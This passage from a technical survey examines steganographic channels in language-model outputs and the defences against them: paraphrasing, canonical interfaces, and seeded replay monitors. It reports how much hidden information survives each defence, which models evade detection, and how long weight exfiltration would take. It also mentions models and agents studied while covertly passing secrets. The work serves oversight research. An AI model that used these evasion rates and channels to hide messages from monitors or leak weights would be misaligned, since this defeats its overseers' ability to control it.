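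Parties that have no shared key are more vulnerable to noise. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found that the number of errors needed to disrupt such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. A cover a hundred times as long needs at most about ten times as many errors, so the monitor can disrupt the channel by altering a smaller share of the text. Spreading a message over more text therefore makes it less robust. The result could apply to two agents trying to agree on their first key, but not to agents that already share one.

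Unlike random flips, real rewriting damages some signals more than others, as Anwar and colleagues found when they tested six signals in their loan experiment. After light paraphrasing, the receiver could still read one wording signal with 84% accuracy. If errors are equally likely in both directions, that signal carries about 0.37 bits per summary. With three summaries about the same applicant and independent errors, the receiver could reach 93% accuracy. An overseer would learn little from the average effect over all six signals, because a sender can use whichever signal survives best.

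### What paraphrasing has achieved

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) introduced an early method for measuring how well paraphrasing limits capacity. A sender program answered a question while hiding a random string of digits in the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo then paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. GPT-4 judged the answer's quality before and after paraphrasing, because a paraphraser that ruined the answer would be useless as a defence.

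The capacity estimate was based on how often the decoder recovered the whole string. For example, if it recovered a 30-bit string 10% of the time, the estimate would be about 2.5 bits per answer. This method counts partial recovery as complete failure, so the estimate can be too low, though two other estimates gave similar results.

In one study, paraphrasing under the right conditions limited even the best encoding methods tested to an average of at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a 128-bit key would take about 43 kilobytes, or roughly 7,000 words. The methods were programs that could call language models without limit, so they were probably stronger than anything models of the time could do alone. But the result covers only the methods tested, so it is not an upper limit for every code or for later models.

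Roger and Greenblatt wanted the paraphraser to be a weaker model than the sender, so that it could not read and preserve the hidden information. Anwar and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in 2026 and trained a paraphraser to translate hidden information into plain language.

Their test used the coin task, with a receiver that knew four codewords and a sentinel that knew none. They rewarded a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for paraphrasing the reasoning so that it helped both readers equally. They penalized the model whenever the receiver could no longer reach an answer it had reached before, because destroying the reasoning would also make it equally useful to both readers.

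| Paraphraser | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.035 | 0.931 |
| Trained only to preserve the answer | 0.512 | 0.045 | 0.912 |
| Trained to close the gap | 0.511 | 0.480 | 0.061 |

Ordinary training barely helped the sentinel, while training on the gap let it use nearly all the information the receiver could use. The receiver lost almost nothing, so this paraphraser did not reduce the channel's capacity. It made the content readable, which helps an overseer who wants to understand a model's reasoning but not one who wants to keep a patient's diagnosis from the receiver. The training required a receiver that knew the code, a sentinel that did not, and coin puzzles with known answers. The experiment doesn't show that the paraphraser would translate codes it hadn't seen in training.

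### What paraphrasing costs

The language model that checked the paraphrased loan summaries found lost or changed content in 3% of light paraphrases, compared with 16% of heavy ones. The share for heavy paraphrases ranged from 12% to 24%, depending on the signal in the summaries.

Anwar and colleagues also paraphrased 2,000 ordinary summaries that contained no code, then asked the sentinel to predict the lender's decisions:

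| Summaries | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for accepted applicants | Accuracy for rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Lightly paraphrased | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Heavily paraphrased | 66% | 74% | 59% |

Heavy paraphrasing lowered the lender's overall accuracy and caused a larger shift towards acceptance. The paraphraser often replaced exact figures with vague descriptions or dropped them, which removed warning signs such as high expenses. In one case, it turned 12 years of employment into "a decade and a half". An overseer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that the defence had made the lender's mistakes more one-sided.

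The steganographic gap can help an overseer check whether rewriting a message, which damages it, provides any protection. Heavy paraphrasing cut the receiver's lead from 52 points to 13 for one layout signal. For a signal in the content, the lead was 28 points before paraphrasing and 30 after, so rewriting would damage the message without closing that channel.

### Why codes in the meaning survive

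Both content signals in the loan experiment survived paraphrasing because the code was in the meaning, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. Anwar and colleagues point out that the paraphraser cannot both keep the content and remove the code in this case.

Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that codes carried by meaning survived standard paraphrasing better than codes carried by particular words. They also found that telling the paraphraser which feature to remove cut the recovery of whole messages by 58 to 72 percentage points, but this requires the overseer to know which feature carries the code.

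A perfect paraphraser, with output that depended only on meaning, would still leave some capacity. According to Pandey and colleagues, earlier work by Motwani and colleagues showed that this capacity is at most the entropy of the meaning. Suppose a document contains 20 facts, and any five of them would make an acceptable summary. There are 15,504 ways to choose five, so the choice can carry up to 13.9 bits however the paraphraser words it. The order of the five facts could carry another 6.9 bits. The monitor can remove those bits by listing the facts in the order they appear in the document.

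To remove the 13.9 bits as well, the overseer would have to decide which five facts belong in the summary, using a rule such as "always report the date, the amount, the two parties and the deadline". Under that rule, the receiver would never learn about an unusual sixth fact that mattered more.

### Comparing the designs

The figures below for menus and scores include all the information the output can carry, including what the receiver is supposed to learn. None of the figures includes information carried by the timing of messages, which the monitor has to control separately.

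| Design | What can remain | Cost to the task | What the overseer relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu of four summaries | 2 bits per message | Nothing outside the menu gets through | A full count of what the receiver can observe |
| Score with one decimal | 3.46 bits per score | Errors of up to 0.05 | A full count of what the receiver can observe |
| Canonical routing message | 0.028 bits about a balanced private bit | No free text | A trusted parser and a measured error rate |
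| Flipping 10% of binary choices | 0.53 bits per choice | One choice in ten changes | Flips that neither party can predict or detect |
| Light paraphrasing of loan summaries | Between none and all of a one-bit secret | 3% of summaries damaged | A code that depends on the wording |
| Heavy paraphrasing of loan summaries | Between almost none and all of a one-bit secret | 16% of summaries damaged, and a bias towards acceptance | A code that depends on wording or layout |
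| Paraphraser trained on the gap | Nearly everything, but in readable form | Almost no loss on the coin task | Access to a receiver that knows the code |

The canonical interface gives the strongest guarantee and does the least damage, but only because the routing task has one correct answer for each incident. An overseer can use it wherever honest senders with the same task-relevant facts would have to give the same answer, such as a clearly defined category, the result of a calculation, or a date copied from a contract. Different formats for the same date or number are easy to standardise.

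A form with several such fields can also be canonical, but each added field weakens the guarantee because the errors add up. If a form has ten fields and the sender gets each wrong 1.4% of the time, up to 14% of forms contain an error. The limit for a balanced private bit then rises from 0.028 to 0.28 bits per form.

This approach doesn't suit open-ended summaries, advice or explanations. Two honest writers can both do the job well while choosing different facts, emphasising different risks or recommending different actions. A monitor can standardise the layout and remove unneeded details, but no parser can determine which of several good answers is the right one. Pandey and colleagues' guarantee therefore excludes receivers that need free text.

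An overseer can sometimes split such a message. In the routing example, the standard text could go to the cloud agent while the free-text description stays on the user's device for a person to read. The cloud agent could still route the incident, but it could no longer receive hidden information through the description. If the cloud agent had to investigate the incident, it would need the description. The overseer would then have to accept a larger leak or give the job to an agent allowed to see the private record.

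## Recomputing the sender's output to check its choices

An overseer can remove the sender's choice among acceptable wordings by fixing in advance the random numbers the language model uses to choose its words. A trusted machine with the same model, input and random numbers should then produce the same text, and a large enough difference is a sign of tampering. The receiver still gets the whole message, which is an advantage over menus and canonical interfaces.

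Recomputing the output restricts even a sender that could match honest message frequencies exactly. A monitor that has the random numbers can compute the one message expected for each input, so almost no entropy remains for hidden information.

### Sampling with a fixed seed

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text. Most current software then adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. This method is called Gumbel-Max sampling because the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is picked with the probability the model assigns to it. A generator produces the random numbers from a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence.

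Suppose a model gives "approved" a probability of 50%, "accepted" 30% and "granted" 20%. Their logits could be the natural logarithms of these probabilities, −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. If the seed adds 0.10, 1.25 and 0.40, the totals are −0.59, 0.05 and −1.21, and the model has to write "accepted" because it has the highest total. Over many seeds, "accepted" is chosen 30% of the time, so the text is as varied as usual. But if a server writes "approved" with this seed, its output does not match the expected output.

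The sender must not be able to choose the seed. If it could pick one of 1,024 seeds, its choice could carry up to 10 bits per response, and every token would still pass the check. The overseer therefore has to commit to a seed before the model starts writing, and prevent the server from secretly rerunning the model to select a response.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The processors that run language models add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests they are handling.

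These tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. If the seed in the example had added 0.90 to "approved" and 1.42 to "accepted", their totals would be 0.207 and 0.216. An error of 0.01 in one logit could then reverse their order.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the model Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different texts. One changed token alters the context for every token after it, so the verifier cannot simply generate its own text and compare it with the sender's. Instead, it works out which token the seed would have selected at each position, given the tokens the sender had actually sent up to that point. It can do this for all positions in one pass, which often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generating them.

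Karvonen and colleagues found that about 99% of tokens matched for two models with 8 billion parameters, on every honest combination of hardware and software. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly 100% matched on identical equipment, 97% between two types of processor and 95% between two software packages, so their headline figure of over 98% is a little too high for some combinations. When tokens differed, there were typically only two or three plausible alternatives.

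Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, because the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token. The seed mainly restricts the sender at the remaining positions, where an unchecked sender would have had the most freedom.

The researchers developed the method to detect errors and cost-cutting by companies that run models for others. In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a few hundred tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They also tried a simpler check that measures how probable the text is on average. A provider could defeat that check by adjusting the randomness until the average looked right, but replay still exposed the compressed model.

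Another of their methods compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal activity and can detect the compressed model from only two tokens. This method doesn't remove the need to replay the random choices, because any text produces valid fingerprints when the right model processes it, whether or not the server chose the words honestly.

### Turning mismatches into a limit

In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues used replay to limit how quickly an attacker who controls a server could smuggle out the model's weights (its learned parameters) in ordinary responses. They describe the problem as a game in which the attacker receives a random string of n bits and must write a response from which a partner can recover it. The attacker wins if the monitor passes the response and the partner gets every bit right. The random string represents the weights, which the researchers assume cannot be compressed.

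In the general version of the game, the attacker and the partner both know the model, the prompt and the seed. A monitor is secure if it rarely flags honest responses and the attacker wins barely more often than by guessing, which has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of success. The guarantee assumes that the verification machine and its logs are trustworthy, that the attacker cannot influence the seed, and that no other channel, such as timing, is available.

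The counting limit now applies at each token position. If the monitor would accept any of k tokens there, the sender's choice carries at most log₂ k bits, which is zero when k is 1. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2% of positions have more than one plausible token. If each of those positions has two options, the limit averages 0.02 bits per token, or 1 bit in a 50-token summary, compared with the 830 bits the summary's format could hold.

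In practice, no sharp line separates plausible tokens from implausible ones, so the researchers score each token by the estimated probability that an honest machine with the same seed would have chosen it, allowing for normal numerical error. A token with a high enough score is "safe". One with a lower score is "suspicious" if its logit is among the model's highest, and "dangerous" otherwise. They added the logit check because about 0.1% of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B received the lowest possible score.

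The estimated leak from a safe token is log₂ of the number of acceptable tokens at that position. For a suspicious token, it is 3 bits if the cut-off is the model's top eight, and for a dangerous token it is about 17 bits, the most that a choice from the whole vocabulary could carry.

They tested four open models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and responses of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the information an attacker could extract fell below 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, which slows extraction more than 200-fold. The false-positive rate was below 0.01%, or one in 10,000 honest tokens. They also mention a rate of 0.1%, but only to illustrate a looser setting. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) also takes the rate behind the main result to be 0.01%. Because this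 rate is per token, an honest 500-token response could have up to about a 5% chance of containing a false alarm.

The 200-fold slowdown overstates the check's effect because it is measured against 17 bits per token, which a sender could never have used in full without writing gibberish. The new limit is half a percent of that, or about 0.09 bits per token. The model that researchers trained for high-capacity steganography hid about 1.8 bits per token, only 20 times the new limit. Measurements by Karvonen and colleagues, on different prompts, imply that honest text from Qwen3-30B-A3B has an entropy of at most about 0.4 bits per token. A sender that already had to imitate such text perfectly might therefore lose only about three quarters of its capacity. The true reduction is probably larger, since 0.09 bits is an upper limit that assumes the sender can fully use every token the monitor would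 accept.

### How long it would take to steal a model

Suppose a server sends out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day and the model's weights occupy one terabyte. If every bit of traffic could carry part of the weights, the theft would take one day. At 0.5% of that rate, 5 gigabytes leave each day and the theft takes 200 days. If each token can instead carry 0.09 bits of hidden information, the theft takes almost a year. At four bytes per token, the server sends 250 billion tokens a day, which can carry about 2.8 gigabytes of the weights.

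A larger data centre could leak the weights much faster. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that records fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a data centre. They consider 200,000 processors that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. At 0.1 bits per token, the processors could leak 40 million bits a second, or a terabyte in under three days. This is a worst case, because it assumes the processors are always busy and the attacker controls every response. But it shows that replay protects the weights only if total traffic is small enough.

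The limit also depends on the prompts. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) measured slowdowns of 146 to 254 times across six models on ordinary prompts, but only 60 to 118 times on hostile ones.

Overseers could lower the limit further by making the calculations reproducible. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already give bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests stay the same. DeepSeek has released software intended to make a large production model reproducible with little overhead. The operator would also have to record details such as which requests the processors handled together. If replay were exact, the monitor could accept only one token at each position, so the choice of tokens could carry no hidden information.

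A tampered server could still send hidden information by pretending to break down partway through a response. Its choice of stopping point in a response of up to 8,000 tokens can convey up to 13 bits. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 processors would normally have about 96 hardware failures a day. Fake breakdowns at that rate could carry about 1,000 bits a day, which is negligible for stealing weights but enough for several encryption keys. The researchers suggest checking for unusual failure rates or having the monitor add fake failures of its own.

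### Accumulating evidence over many responses

An overseer still has to decide how many mismatches justify an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. The rule flagged at least 98% of honest runs of 250 responses. A rate of one false alarm in 10,000 tokens would produce a similar result, because each run contains tens of thousands of tokens. Rinberg and colleagues had left overseers to decide how to combine the scores, so the result counts against this rule and not against scoring itself.

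Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose combining weak evidence from many responses. They first calibrate their method while the overseer trusts the server. Counting responses that contain a mismatch would be almost useless, because 41% to 87% of honest responses contained at least one, depending on the model, so they also account for how close the two leading tokens were. On honest machines, mismatches occurred about 10% to 40% of the time when the tokens were closest, but less than 0.1% of the time when the gap was wide.

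The method tracks seven events, from a mismatch at any gap to a mismatch at a very wide gap. For each model, the researchers used 125 honest responses to set the gaps and another 125 to estimate how often each event occurs. They used a cautious upper limit for each rate so that a calibration sample with unusually few mismatches would not make later honest responses look suspicious.

The monitor then gives each event an evidence value of 1 and, after every response, multiplies it by a number that depends on whether the event occurred. Suppose the event occurs in 10% of honest responses. At the largest step the method allows, the monitor multiplies the value by 5.5 if the event occurs and halves it if not. The average multiplier for an honest server is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the expected evidence does not grow. If tampering made the event occur in half of all responses, the evidence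 would typically grow 2.75-fold every two responses and pass 200 after about eleven.

The monitor sets the size of each step using only earlier responses. It averages the seven evidence values and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The risk of a false alarm is at most 0.5%, for the same reason that a gambler who starts with $1, never borrows, and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that calibration underestimated an event's rate.

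The overseer can therefore check after every response, for as long as the server runs, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. This holds only if the prompts, model, hardware and software remain comparable to those used in calibration. The server's outputs during calibration must also be untampered, since the monitor would otherwise treat tampering as normal.

The researchers tested four models with 1,000 runs each, drawing 250 responses at random for every run. The new method raised no false alarms on honest runs. When an attacker knew the model but not the seed, the method detected the attacker in every run, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. The researchers estimate that this attacker could send at most 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token.

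Results were mixed against an attacker who also knew the seed. The table shows the share of runs in which the monitor raised an alarm within 250 responses, at three rates of hidden information in bits per token:

| Model | Low rate | Middle rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
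| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token. Their honest responses had roughly three to four times as many mismatches per token as those of the other two, including more at wide gaps, so tampering stood out less. This may be because a tiny numerical error can change which sub-networks the model uses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because the four models also differ in other ways. All the runs for a given model and setting reuse the same 250 responses, so the percentages may not hold for other prompts or equipment.

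### What a few hundredths of a bit can carry

At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes about 8,500 tokens, or 17 responses of 500 tokens each. Leaking a terabyte of weights, or 8 × 10¹² bits, takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens. The server that sends 1,000 gigabytes of text a day could leak the key in a fraction of a second and the weights in almost three years.

The monitor never detected hidden data sent at this rate on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The 250 responses in each run contained about 70,000 tokens, enough to carry roughly 2,100 hidden bits, or eight such keys.

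The monitor's alarm can come too late to protect a small secret. On Qwen3-32B, the informed attacker's high rate triggered an alarm after a median of 30 responses. At about 450 tokens per response, about 640 bits had leaked by then. At the middle rate, the alarm came after a median of 85 responses, and the attacker leaked more before detection, about 980 bits. Checking each response before releasing it would not solve this, because the evidence in any one response may be too weak. An overseer who needs to protect a key has to keep it away from the server or strictly limit how many tokens the server can send.

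### When the honest output contains the hidden information

Replay can show that a server did not run the approved model faithfully, but it cannot rule out hidden information in the model's own output. If training has taught the model to use a private code, the trusted copy will reproduce the coded message token for token. The loan model that Anwar and colleagues trained to signal an applicant's nationality would pass this test.

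The tampered senders in the routing experiment would not pass this check, because the tampering was in the software around the model. To send a random private bit reliably, that software would have to replace the seeded message about half the time, whenever that message had the wrong code value, even in the distribution-preserving sender. A verifier that knew the seeds would probably find the tampering within a few messages.

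The verifier would need the model's complete input, including the private record, which again rules out an outside auditor. It would also need the model's weights, so customers of a company that keeps its weights secret could not run the check themselves.

Replay also fails to catch instructions that someone has planted in a document the model reads, because the trusted machine reads the same document and produces the same compromised message. It would not have exposed the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that Dineen and colleagues studied either. The agents' own models wrote the summaries that carried the secret, so a faithful replay would have confirmed that the summaries were genuine.
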